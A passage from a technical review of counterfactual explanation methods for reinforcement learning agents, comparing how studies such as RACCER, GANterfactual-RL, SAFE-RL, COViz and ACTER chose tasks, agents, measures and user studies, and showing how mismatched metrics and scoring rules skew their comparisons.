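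State A differs from the original in one square but lies six actions away. The agent would take each action with probability 0.7, and 5 of 10 test runs fail. State B differs in three squares and lies two actions away. The agent would take these actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and 2 of 10 runs fail. Gajcin and Dusparic allowed paths of up to 20 actions, so the path length is divided by 20 here.

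| Measure (lower is better) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1/25 = **0.04** | 3/25 = 0.12 |
| Reachability | 6/20 = 0.30 | 2/20 = **0.10** |
| Policy fidelity | 1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = **0.28** |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 5/10 = 0.50 | 2/10 = **0.20** |
| Sum of the last three, equally weighted | 1.68 | **0.58** |

A scores better on sparsity, while B scores better on the sum of RACCER's measures. A researcher who used only sparsity, the classifier measure, would recommend A, even though it takes three times as many actions to reach as B and fails in half the runs.

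B scores better than A on all three path measures, so it would have the better total with any positive weights. If sparsity were added to the sum, it would need about 14 times the weight of the other measures for A to tie with B. With the preprint's mistaken equation 6, B's uncertainty would be 0.80 and its total 1.18, still lower than A's. The mistake could have reversed the result if the totals had been closer.

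Some of B's lead is less well founded than the rest. More than half of it comes from policy fidelity, which depends on the scale of the rewards. Ten runs, the number Gajcin and Dusparic used, are also rather few for measuring uncertainty. Two paths that both fail 35% of the time would differ by three or more failures in about a quarter of ten-run tests.

### When an unreachable state is a good answer

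Reachability should not simply replace sparsity. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search for the smallest change to a state that makes the agent act differently, and deliberately allow states the agent could never reach. They want to help developers find out what a decision depends on, and a developer can put the agent in any state to see what it does.

One of their tests uses a small taxi game. The taxi is on the same square as its passenger, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. Moving the taxi one square, or the passenger to another landmark, makes the agent drive instead. Changing the destination does not affect the pickup. An untrained agent in the same state drives into a wall, and small changes to the state lead it to other arbitrary actions. A developer can see from this that the trained agent has learned when a pickup makes sense, without knowing whether the taxi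 could have got from the original state to the changed ones.

For this purpose, state A in the worked example may well be the better explanation, because it isolates a single square that affects the decision. State B is more useful to someone who wants to bring about the other decision. The survey mostly considers this kind of user. In its example from the strategy game StarCraft, a user who asks why the agent did not attack learns that the agent would first have to build an army. A player can act on that, but a passenger in a self-driving car usually cannot steer and may only want to know what the car was reacting to.

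Even for developers, "the smallest change" depends on how someone describes the state, as sparsity did on the dragon grid. Elashkin and Grumberg measure a change by summing the differences in numerical features and adding 1 for each categorical feature that changes. Moving the passenger to another landmark adds 1 if the location is a category but can add more if it is a pair of coordinates, so the choice of description may change which counterfactual is closest. Elashkin and Grumberg leave the description to the user, which is reasonable for a debugging tool but would not work for a comparison between research groups.

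### Fifteen kinds of question

All the measures so far assume that a user wants to know which state would have led to a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this assumption is too narrow for reinforcement learning. An agent may act as it does because of its goal or because it values speed over safety, and the user may care about a whole route more than a single turn.

They list five things that could have been different: the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preferred objective, an outside event, and the social or legal expectations on the agent. Each could change a single action, a plan (a sequence of actions) or the whole policy, which makes fifteen combinations. The list draws on *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), in which Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz apply attribution theory, the psychological study of how people explain events, to artificial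 agents. The examples below imagine a self-driving taxi, and several adapt cases from the survey.

| What is different | Another action | Another plan | Another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features** | If the light had been green, the taxi would have driven on. | If the passenger had been across the river, it would have taken the bridge. | If the battery had been low, it would have switched to an energy-saving policy. |
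| **Goal** | If it had been dropping off its passenger, not collecting another, it would have turned left. | With that goal, it would have taken the shorter route. | If its job had been to deliver parcels, it would have followed a delivery policy. |
| **Objective** | If it had preferred safety to speed, it would have braked. | With that preference, it would have avoided the motorway. | With that preference, it would have driven more slowly everywhere. |
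| **Event** | If no pedestrian had stepped out, it would have kept going. | If the road had not been blocked, it would have taken its usual route. | If there had been no snowstorm, it would have followed its normal policy. |
| **Expectation** | If the law had allowed turning on red, it would have turned. | If residents had not expected quiet at night, it would have driven through the village. | If the custom had been to drive on the left, it would have done so everywhere. |

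RACCER and the methods that the survey reviews answer only the question in the top left corner. Gajcin and Dusparic consider that question suitable for simple tasks with one goal, one objective and no randomness, such as deterministic games. It is less useful when the actions are very small. A passenger might ask why a car took the longer road, but would rarely ask why it changed its steering angle by one degree.

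A single test cannot cover all fifteen combinations, partly because they require different agents. The agent on the dragon grid has one goal and one set of rewards, so nobody can ask what it would do with another goal. Retraining it with different rewards produces a second agent, whose behaviour doesn't necessarily explain the first one's. To ask about goals or objectives, researchers need a task with several of them and an agent that can switch between them.

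The collection of test states would also have to change. If a taxi is on its way to collect a passenger, a recording of its behaviour may contain no state where it is in the same place with a different goal. A method that searches the recording for a counterfactual would then find none, and a plausibility measure based on the recording would rate the correct counterfactual as unrealistic.

Distance is another obstacle, because there is no obvious way to measure how far "safety first" is from "speed first", or whether changing a goal counts for more than moving a car by ten metres. Sparsity would count a new goal as one changed feature, the same as one changed square on a grid. Gajcin and Dusparic say that the measure should weight such changes differently, and suggest research on the similarity of reward functions as a starting point, but they don't propose a formula.

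Even validity would need a new definition. A researcher can check an action by querying the policy in one state. Checking a plan requires running the agent for many steps and deciding how closely it must follow the desired route. If the taxi makes 19 of the 20 expected turns, one group might call the counterfactual valid and another might not. Checking a policy would require comparing behaviour across a large number of states.

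The survey does not explain all the combinations in the same detail, and the one in the top right corner is hard to interpret. A policy covers every state, so changing the state does not normally produce another policy. Asking which change in the state would lead to another policy makes sense if the agent can choose between several policies, as the taxi with the low battery can, but most agents in this research have only one.

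Other researchers have asked questions that don't fit the table. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, a 2023 method by Deshmukh and colleagues that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give the agent a chosen level of return. The method measures the change by how much the agent's action probabilities shift. In a driving task, a similar search for a policy with fewer collisions might find that the car should slow down more often when another vehicle is close ahead, and otherwise drive as before.

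*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that starts from a recorded sequence of actions, τ, and looks for a similar sequence, τ′, with a higher return. It minimises

D(τ, τ′) + (G(τ) − G(τ′)) / λ,

where D is the distance between the two sequences of actions, G is the return and λ sets the balance between them. In both methods, the agent's behaviour is what changes and the return is the result, as in the comparisons of action sequences mentioned earlier. Neither method returns an alternative starting state, so a benchmark that scored only counterfactual states would have nothing to measure.

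## Which tasks, agents and measures have published studies used instead?

Researchers had no common test for their explanation methods, so they picked a task, trained an agent and chose what to measure. The first method for explaining agents that play from images came from Oregon State University. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the Atari video games Q\*bert, Seaquest, Crazy Climber and Space Invaders.

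### An agent that cannot see its own ship

A counterfactual in this method is an altered picture of the game. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, and the altered picture shows that the agent would have moved right if one enemy had not been there.

The method splits the agent's neural network into one part that condenses an image into 256 numbers and another that turns those numbers into a probability for each action. A separate network compresses the image while discarding whatever would reveal the agent's action, and a generator learns to redraw the image from the compressed version and the action probabilities. The generator's only information about the action comes from those probabilities, so changing them changes the redrawn image.

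Another network maps the 256 numbers to a smoother space, where small steps are less likely to lead to impossible pictures. Write w₀ for the point in this space that belongs to the original image, and p(a′ | w) for the probability of the target action at a point w. The program looks for the w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | w)).

The first term keeps the new point close to the original one, and the second falls as the target action becomes more likely. The results are uneven. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one counterfactual shows the submarine in two places at once.

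Olson and colleagues evaluated their pictures in two studies with non-experts, both on Space Invaders, rather than with formulas. They thought that no formula could measure whether a picture helps someone understand the agent. The probability of the target action, for example, can be high for a picture that anyone would recognise as fake or for one with changes too small to see.

In the first study, 30 people played the game for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real game images averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they look equally real, since the gap was almost a full point.

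The second study used a flawed agent, trained with the part of the screen showing its own ship hidden. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people could not reliably pick it out by watching it play. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction, then looked at ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Half of them saw the new method's counterfactuals. The other half saw the most similar image in which the agent chose a different action, taken from a recording of 25 million steps, with similarity measured inside the agent's network.

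| Type of explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Nearest recorded image | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Of the people who saw the generated counterfactuals, 60% could also name the specific flaw afterwards, while none could before. The improvement probably didn't come from having a second try, because the other group, which saw recorded images, had one too and did slightly worse. The paper contradicts itself about that group. One passage says the recorded images helped significantly, but the published counts show a decline that was not significant.

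The two groups also saw answers to different queries. The original states were the same, but Olson and colleagues chose the target action differently to show each method at its best. For the generated pictures, they picked the action that caused the largest change in the smooth space, and for the recorded images, they picked the action with the nearest match. They also increased one setting for the flawed agent so that its counterfactuals would contain visible changes. These choices are reasonable for a demonstration, but researchers repeating the comparison with a third method would have to decide which rule to follow.

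This kind of explanation was well suited to exposing the flaw, because participants only had to notice that the blind agent's ship never moved in any of its counterfactuals.

### The same two agents, two years later

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether counterfactuals also help with harder questions, such as what strategy an agent follows. Their method, GANterfactual-RL, adapts StarGAN, a program that converts photographs from one category to another. They treat each action as a category, so frames in which Pacman goes left form one group and frames in which he goes right form another. The method then creates a counterfactual by converting a "left" frame into a "right" one.

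One network, G, makes the conversion. A second network learns to tell real frames from converted ones and to guess which action the agent would take in each. To discourage unnecessary changes, the program also converts the frame back and penalises any difference from the original:

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁,

where a is the agent's original action. The method needs only a recording of frames and actions, whereas Olson's needs access to the agent's network.

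Huber and colleagues were well placed to compare their method fairly with Matthew Olson's 2021 method. Olson was a co-author, and the team used his published code, training settings and two Space Invaders agents. They added the three Pacman agents from the previous section. Their method had higher validity for all five agents, changed fewer colour values and took about a hundredth of a second per picture. Olson's method made the agent choose the target action in only 17% to 28% of cases.

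In this test, only 17% of the pictures for the agent that could not see its ship were valid counterfactuals. This is strange because, in the 2021 user study, pictures from the same method had helped 27 of 30 people find that agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that people can spot an ignored object even if the picture does not change the agent's action. If so, a picture can be useful without being a valid counterfactual, at least for this task.

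The way Huber and colleagues measured validity may also have lowered the scores. The agents use four consecutive frames to detect movement, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one. The researchers therefore gave the agents four copies of the generated frame, so the input showed no movement.

In one user study, participants saw five important moments from the play of each of three Pacman agents and had to pick out the objects that mattered most to that agent, such as ghosts or power pills. They scored one point for each agent they answered correctly.

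| What participants saw | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Game images only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Images with Olson's counterfactuals | 28 | 1.18 |
| Images with GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group's advantage over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at the explanations. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people, while the control group, which was shown no explanations, lost none. The remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may therefore have been more attentive, which could account for some of the difference.

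Participants also had to choose the better agent for scoring points or for surviving. Neither type of counterfactual helped them choose, and people who saw no counterfactuals were more satisfied than those who saw Olson's.

### A third comparison reverses the ranking

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, tested both earlier methods against a new one. Their method first makes a saliency map, m, which gives each pixel a value near 1 if it strongly influences the agent and near 0 if it does not. The generator then pays a penalty for altering pixels that do not matter:

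‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁,

where ⊙ means that the program multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. It also generates all four frames that the agent looks at, not just one.

Samadi and colleagues tested three methods on Pong, Space Invaders, Ms Pacman, a simulated highway and a simulated roundabout. Each environment had three agents, trained with the common algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. This makes 45 experiments, which the team offers as a benchmark for future work. Three of them have no scores because Olson's method could not learn from the large roundabout images. The code and data are public, so other researchers can use the same tests, but the tests will be a benchmark in the stricter sense only once other researchers adopt them.

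On Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, the two earlier methods swapped places. The table compares their validity in both studies.

| Game and agent | Tested by | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, normal agent | Huber and colleagues | 18% | **70%** |
| Space Invaders, flawed agent | Huber and colleagues | 17% | **53%** |
| Space Invaders, DQN | Samadi and colleagues | **100%** | 30% |
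| Space Invaders, PPO | Samadi and colleagues | **100%** | 35% |
| Space Invaders, A2C | Samadi and colleagues | **71%** | 34% |
| Pacman, blue-ghost agent | Huber and colleagues | 28% | **59%** |
| Pacman, power-pill agent | Huber and colleagues | 20% | **49%** |
| Pacman, fear-ghost agent | Huber and colleagues | 20% | **46%** |
| Pacman, DQN | Samadi and colleagues | **100%** | 37% |
| Pacman, PPO | Samadi and colleagues | **100%** | 41% |
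| Pacman, A2C | Samadi and colleagues | **76%** | 25% |

Samadi and colleagues attribute the high scores of Olson's method to overfitting. They found that it kept generating the same few scenes, which made the agent choose the target action but had little to do with the original image. Their explanation is plausible, since the method changed between 53% and 93% of the pixels in these two games. If it is right, a validity of 100% can be a sign of failure. Their new method reached a validity of only 39% to 57% in these games, although the paper claims superior validity in general.

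The explanation does not account for the low scores in the earlier study. The two teams used different agents and prepared the frames differently. The settings also differed, because Samadi and colleagues tried several network sizes for Olson's method while Huber's team kept the published sizes. Readers cannot tell from the two papers which of these differences reversed the ranking.

The roundabout results show that how good a method looks can depend heavily on the measure, even within one study. GANterfactual-RL changed every pixel, but only by tiny amounts, so it had the worst possible sparsity and much better proximity than the new method.

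Samadi and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. They argue that earlier user studies had already shown that counterfactuals help, and that pictures with fewer changes should be easier to understand. They may be right, but the participants in those studies saw pictures from other methods.

### Was Atari a shared task in practice?

All three studies used games from the same Atari collection. All three included Space Invaders, and two included Ms Pacman. Atari games are free, quick to run and familiar to reinforcement learning researchers. Space Invaders also suits user studies because, as Olson and colleagues note, a newcomer can learn it in minutes.

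The three teams set up the games differently, however. Olson's Space Invaders agents chose an action every seven frames and saw images of 80 by 80 pixels, while those of Samadi and colleagues saw 84 by 84. For Pacman, Huber and colleagues removed four of the nine possible actions because they would have confused participants. Users therefore cannot ask why these agents did not move up and right, so the possible queries also depend on the study.

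Atari games also lack most of what Gajcin and Dusparic wanted from a benchmark environment: several goals, competing objectives and chance. A standard Atari agent has one goal, a high score, and everything it achieves is added into that one number. Huber's three Pacman agents pursue different rewards, but none can switch between objectives.

The games also involve little chance. Huber and colleagues started each game with up to 30 idle steps to make it less predictable. If nothing else varies, a sequence of actions from a given state either always works or never does, so RACCER's third measure, stochastic uncertainty, is always 0 or 1 and adds almost nothing to a simple validity check.

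Researchers saw the need for other tasks early on. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), an early version of the Oregon State work, described plans to go beyond Atari, but the full paper two years later still used only Atari games.

### Three studies on the same highway

The driving simulator highway-env has much of what Atari lacks. The agent drives on a multi-lane road and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on as it is. Its rewards can combine speed, safety and keeping to a preferred lane, and the agent does not control the other cars. Samadi and colleagues used it, as did two other teams with quite different methods.

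*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that changes one action instead of producing a counterfactual state. COViz makes a driving agent take its second-best action, lets it drive normally for seven steps, and shows the result beside what actually happened.

Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different preferences for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two preferences mattered more to an agent. They compared COViz with reward decomposition, which uses a bar chart to show how much of each type of reward the agent expects, and with a combination of the two.

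| What participants saw | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | **64%** | **63%** |

The combination was clearly the most useful, but 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last, so asking people which explanation they liked would have led to the opposite conclusion.

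The choice of moments also affected the results. Amitai and colleagues first tried moments where the best action was worth far more than the alternatives, but the agent returned to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost the same. They switched to moments where the two paths ended in states of very different value. When they repeated the study with randomly chosen moments, people given either explanation alone did worse than a coin toss on the less informative ones.

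In a driving task, *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for changes to the car's last five actions that would have avoided a crash. Running a trained agent 1,000 times produced 247 crashes. In a second task, Farm, the agent waters and harvests a tomato plant in changing weather, and 62 of 2,000 runs ended with a dead plant.

No earlier method did quite the same thing, so Gajcin and Dusparic built comparison methods from five rules for finding important moments, such as moments when the agent was unsure what to do. The original rules only identify a moment, so they added a step that replaces the action at that moment with random alternatives until one avoids the failure.

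ACTER found a solution for 89% of the crashes, compared with 53% for the best competing method, and its solutions were also more reliable when the other cars behaved differently. But each competing method could change only one action, while ACTER could change all five, so the competing methods might have solved more crashes with a second change. The same restriction gave them better scores for proximity and sparsity.

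The user study was less encouraging. Of the 60 participants, half saw ACTER's corrected sequences, and half saw only which action was responsible for the crash. Both groups then identified the responsible action in about 42% of new crashes. The ACTER group found a correction in 17% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the other group. The ACTER group was nevertheless more confident that they understood the agent, so measuring confidence alone would have made the explanations look effective.

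Suppose a car on this highway speeds up and a user asks why it did not slow down. SAFE-RL would draw a picture in which the car does slow down, and in one published example the picture showed the car surrounded by other vehicles. COViz could show what would have happened over the next few seconds if the car had slowed down. ACTER lets users define failure, so it could treat the higher speed as a failure and look for changes to earlier actions that would have avoided it. All three could be good explanations, but they answer different questions, so it is not obvious how to rank them on one scale.

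The studies also represent the state differently. Samadi and colleagues' agents received images of 128 by 512 pixels, Amitai's a table of 25 numbers, and ACTER's the positions and speeds of nearby cars. As on the dragon grid, the sparsity of a counterfactual depends on how the state is represented.

### Grids and other tasks

*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) reused the dragon grid and added Frozen Lake. A semifactual changes the state without changing the decision, as in "even if the wall had been a tree, the agent would still have walked around it". A good semifactual is far from the original state, because "even if your income were twice as high" is more informative than "even if you earned a pound more". Proximity, which is desirable in a counterfactual, is therefore undesirable in a semifactual.

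The team tested two search methods, one looking forwards and one backwards, against S-GEN, which comes from classifier research. S-GEN returns a state but no path to it, so the team had to search for a path separately before scoring it. On Frozen Lake, S-GEN scored 0.97 for policy fidelity and the new methods scored 0.14 and 0.17, where 0 is best. Part of this gap could come from the paths the separate search found.

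Ninety people then predicted the agent's next action on the dragon grid. They were right 69% of the time after seeing S-GEN's explanations, and 75% and 78% of the time after seeing those from the two new methods. The differences were not statistically significant, and Gajcin and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to reveal an advantage.

More recent studies have added further tasks instead of settling on the existing ones. The 2025 method for continuous actions, which searches for a similar sequence of actions with a higher return, was tested on insulin dosing for diabetes and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. STACHE, also from 2025, was tested on a taxi game. In 2026, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic compared four methods, including GANterfactual-RL and RACCER, on the same task, their bike-sharing simulation.

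### The same name for different measures

Several studies report scores for "sparsity", "fidelity" or "stochastic uncertainty", but the numbers often have little to do with each other.

| Name | Where | What the number means | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Huber and colleagues | Share of colour values that stay the same | Higher |
| Sparsity | SAFE-RL | Share of pixels that change | Lower |
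| Sparsity | ACTER | Share of past actions that change | Lower |
| Fidelity | Olson and colleagues | How real the image looks to people | Higher |
| Fidelity | RACCER, semifactual study | One minus the chance that the agent takes the path | Lower |
| Stochastic uncertainty | RACCER | Share of runs in which the target action does not follow | Lower |
| Stochastic uncertainty | ACTER | Chance that the new actions avoid the failure | Higher |
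| Stochastic uncertainty | Semifactual study | Chance that the agent's action stays the same | Lower |

Some of these differences are harmless. For example, a reader can convert Huber's sparsity to SAFE-RL's by subtracting it from 1. Others change what the measure means, as with the three versions of stochastic uncertainty, which all come from the same research group.

In the semifactual study, it is unclear whether a high or low value is better. The study reports low values as better, in line with the idea that a good "even if" explanation explores situations where the decision might easily have changed, but its search program looks for high values. On the dragon grid, S-GEN scored about 0.46 and the new methods 0.80 and 0.84, so S-GEN wins only if lower is better. The order is reversed on Frozen Lake, where S-GEN scored 0.98 and the new methods 0.86 and 0.87.

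Printed formulas do not always match the reported numbers either. ACTER has a measure called recency, which should favour changes to the most recent actions. With k past actions, the paper defines it as

(number of changed actions) × 2 / (k(k + 1)).

In the highway task, k is 5, so changing one action should always give a score of 1 × 2/30, or about 0.07. But the rival methods, which change exactly one action, have average scores between 0.09 and 0.31. The program presumably multiplies each change by its distance from the crash, a step missing from the printed formula. This would give values from 0.07 to 0.33. Another group that implemented the formula as printed would get a measure that ignores recency.

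The tasks given to human participants also varied between studies. Participants had to find a flawed agent, name the objects that mattered to an agent, work out its preferences, correct a crash or predict its next action. A score of 90% for finding a flawed agent can't be compared with 78% for predicting an agent's next action.

### How much do the studies have in common?

The table below lists seven of the studies. For RACCER it names only the three measures that the previous section explained.

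| Study | What changes | Environments | Explained agents | Rivals | Computed measures | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues, 2021 | Game image | Q\*bert, Seaquest, Crazy Climber, Space Invaders | Normal agents; one that cannot see its ship | Nearest recorded image; simplified version of the method | None | 30 and 60 |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Game image | Pacman, Space Invaders | Three new Pacman agents; Olson's two Space Invaders agents | Olson's method | Validity, proximity, sparsity, time | 81 |
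| RACCER, 2023 | State, through future actions | Tasks including the dragon grid | Newly trained | Searches guided by classifier measures | Reachability, policy fidelity, stochastic uncertainty | A user study |
| Amitai and colleagues, 2023 | One action | Highway | Three with different preferences | Reward decomposition | None | 115 and 49 |
| ACTER, 2024 | Past actions | Highway, Farm | One for each task | Five rules for finding important moments | Validity, proximity, sparsity, stochastic uncertainty, recency, diversity | 60 |
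| SAFE-RL, 2024 | Four game or road images | Highway, roundabout, Pong, Space Invaders, Ms Pacman | Three for each task | Olson's method; GANterfactual-RL | Validity, proximity, sparsity, two measures of image quality | None |
| Semifactual study, 2024 | State, but not the decision | Dragon grid, Frozen Lake | One for each task | S-GEN | Path length, policy fidelity, stochastic uncertainty, exceptionality, distance, diversity | 90 |

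The next table counts how many of the 21 possible pairs of the seven studies share a task, an agent or a measure. A measure counts as shared only if both studies calculate it the same way, though one may report it as a proportion and the other as a percentage. The count leaves out coverage, which measures how often a method returns an answer, not how good the answer is.

| Both studies have the same... | Pairs out of 21 | Which pairs |
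|---|---|---|
| Environment | 7 | Three pairs through Space Invaders, three through the highway, one through the dragon grid |
| Explained agent | 1 | Olson and Huber |
| Formula for a measure | 2 | Huber and SAFE-RL (validity); RACCER and the semifactual study (path length and policy fidelity) |
| Rival method | 1 | Huber and SAFE-RL (Olson's method) |

The other 14 pairs have none of the four in common. This count covers only the studies listed, and a longer list could change the proportions. It also defines a shared environment loosely, treating the highway as one task whether the agent receives images or numbers.

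Some of the overlap comes from shared authors. Olson co-wrote the paper that reused his agents, and Gajcin and Dusparic wrote both papers that share the dragon grid and policy fidelity. Outside those two pairs, no two studies explain the same agent, and only Huber's study and SAFE-RL share a formula.

Huber's study and SAFE-RL come closest to using a common test. They share two games, a formula for validity and a baseline method, but they test different agents. Their results also differ on which of the two earlier methods more often produces valid counterfactuals.

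## What goes wrong when two methods are compared without a common benchmark?

The 2024 conference version of the RACCER paper compares the method directly with GANterfactual-RL, which converts a "left" frame into a "right" one. Gajcin and Dusparic ran both methods on the same agents and queries, which avoids the mismatched agents that spoil comparisons between studies. They report that RACCER did better on both the classifier measures and the measures they had designed for reinforcement learning. They also published enough numbers for readers to check how much this result depends on their choice of task, rival method and scoring rules.

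### How RACCER searches

RACCER builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the state in the query, each branch is an action, and each further node is a state that the action leads to. The program repeats four steps:

1. It follows the branches down to a state that it has not yet expanded.
2. It tries every available action there and adds the resulting states to the tree.
3. It scores each new state by the weighted sum of reachability, policy fidelity and stochastic uncertainty.
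4. It passes the scores back up, so that each branch carries the average score of the states beyond it.

After 300 rounds, the program returns the best valid state in the tree.

In step 1, the program has to balance branches that have scored well against branches it has hardly tried. At a node n, it takes the action a with the highest value of

q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a)),

where q(n, a) is the average score of the branch, N(n) is the number of visits to the node, N(n, a) is the number of times the program took that action there, and C sets the bonus for neglected branches. The weights of −1 make all scores negative, so the best are those closest to zero. Suppose C is 1 and the program has visited a node 20 times. A branch that it took 15 times, with an average of −0.4, gets −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05. A branch that it took twice, with an average of −0.9, gets −0.9 + 1.22 = 0.32, so the program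 explores the second branch despite its worse average.

The search can't go very deep. The dragon grid has six actions, so the program needs 259 rounds to cover every sequence of up to four actions, even without randomness. 300 rounds reach only a tiny fraction of the longer paths, which can have up to 20 actions.

### What the comparison found

The two tasks were the dragon grid (Stochastic GridWorld in the paper) and Frozen Lake, where the agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. For each task, Gajcin and Dusparic trained one agent until it stopped improving and another for a tenth of that time. They used 500 queries for the dragon grid and 400 for Frozen Lake. The table gives the results for the fully trained agents.

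| Measure | Better if | Dragon grid: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon grid: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Higher | **100%** | 75.4% | **100%** | 80.75% |
| Realistic | Higher | 76% | **100%** | 100% | 100% |
| Proximity | Higher | 0.98 | **0.99** | 0.90 | **0.96** |
| Sparsity | Lower | 0.19 | **0.11** | 0.61 | **0.14** |
| Validity | Higher | 0.58 | **1.0** | 0.46 | **1.0** |
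| Reachability | Lower | 0.98 | **0.13** | 1.0 | **0.15** |
| Policy fidelity | Lower | 1.0 | **0.79** | 1.0 | **0.60** |
| Stochastic uncertainty | Lower | 0.99 | **0.18** | 1.0 | **0.08** |

Gajcin and Dusparic expected GANterfactual-RL to perform worse with the undertrained agents. An undertrained agent acts partly at random, which makes the groups of states for each action harder to tell apart. On the dragon grid, the share of realistic counterfactuals fell from 76% to 47%, but validity hardly changed, at 0.55. On Frozen Lake, validity fell from 0.46 to 0.20.

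The paper concludes that RACCER explained the undertrained agents about as well as the trained ones. This is true on most measures, but on Frozen Lake its coverage dropped from 80.75% to 43.5%, so it left more than half of the queries unanswered.

### Most of the measures favoured one side in advance

RACCER discards invalid states before it returns a counterfactual, so its validity is 1.0 by design. It also changes the state only through legal actions, so its counterfactuals always obey the rules of the game. It searches for counterfactuals with low values of reachability, policy fidelity and stochastic uncertainty, whereas GANterfactual-RL does not model actions. Coverage favours GANterfactual-RL, because its network redraws any state it receives and so always returns an output.

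That leaves proximity and sparsity as the only measures whose results were not settled in advance. RACCER did better on both, which surprised Gajcin and Dusparic because GANterfactual-RL penalizes unnecessary changes and RACCER does not. But RACCER's averages on the dragon grid cover only the 377 queries it answered, while GANterfactual-RL's cover all 500.

A fair comparison would use the same 377 queries for both methods. Those figures are not in the paper, but the published averages limit what they could be. To match RACCER's sparsity of 0.11 on the shared queries, GANterfactual-RL would have to average about 0.44 on the other 123 queries, which means changing 11 of 25 squares. That seems unlikely, so RACCER's lead on sparsity is probably real. To match RACCER's proximity of 0.99, GANterfactual-RL would need to average only 0.95 on the other queries, which is quite possible. The lead on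 proximity may therefore come from the choice of queries.

### An image method on a small grid

Huber and colleagues built GANterfactual-RL for colour images from Atari games. A slightly wrong pixel does little harm there, but a slightly wrong value on a grid can turn a tree into a wall. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that this difference explains GANterfactual-RL's poor results on proximity and sparsity in their comparison.

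The mismatch did not obviously reduce validity. GANterfactual-RL scored between 0.46 and 0.70 for the five Atari agents in its own paper, and 0.58 and 0.46 for the trained agents here. But a five-by-five grid is far simpler than an Atari screen, and a method designed for grids might have scored much higher.

How the input is prepared could matter as much as its type, since cleaning the recorded states made a large difference in Pacman. The RACCER paper says that the rival method's networks learned from states in the agent's play, but it does not mention whether those states were cleaned. Its table of settings covers the tree search and the loss weights, but not the size or training of the rival method's networks.

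The dragon grid also suits RACCER, because its obstacles and regrowing trees pose the difficulties RACCER was designed to handle. It is reasonable to test a method on the problem it is meant to solve, but the result is weak evidence of how well the method works in other games.

### States that were missing from the tree

GANterfactual-RL returns a counterfactual state without a path. To score it on the three path measures, Gajcin and Dusparic built a tree from the original state and looked for the counterfactual in that tree. If they did not find it, they gave the counterfactual a 1, the worst possible value, on all three.

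This rule produced nearly all of the rival's path scores. If the rival's states that were found in the tree were as close as RACCER's, an average reachability of 0.98 means that only about 2% of its states were found there. On Frozen Lake, the averages of 1.0 imply that almost none were. The three rows of the table therefore repeat a single finding, that the state was not in the tree, and counting them as three separate wins for RACCER gives that finding too much weight.

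A missing state may be unreachable, or the search may have been too small to find it. Many of the missing states were probably unreachable. GANterfactual-RL often added or removed trees and walls on the dragon grid, and it changed 61% of the features on Frozen Lake, far more than moving the agent across the ice would change. An exact check looks feasible for the dragon grid. With the dragon in a fixed place, the agent can stand on 24 squares, and each of the five squares in the middle column can be empty or hold a tree or a wall. That makes at most 24 × 3⁵ = 5,832 states, few enough for a program to list all those the agent can reach.

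The rule was also one-sided, because a state without a path got the worst score of 1, while a query that RACCER couldn't answer was left out of the average. If RACCER's 123 unanswered queries on the dragon grid also counted as 1, its reachability would rise from 0.13 to 0.34, its policy fidelity from 0.79 to 0.84 and its stochastic uncertainty from 0.18 to 0.38. All three would still be better than its rival's, but its lead on policy fidelity would be small.

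### Counting the unanswered queries

The same correction works for validity and realism. If an unanswered query counts as a failure, the score over all queries is

coverage × score over the answered queries.

GANterfactual-RL answered everything, so its scores stay the same.

| Task and agent | Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER as published | RACCER over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon grid, trained | Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | **0.754** |
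| Dragon grid, trained | Realistic | **0.76** | 1.0 | 0.754 |
| Dragon grid, undertrained | Validity | 0.55 | 1.0 | **0.776** |
| Dragon grid, undertrained | Realistic | 0.47 | 1.0 | **0.776** |
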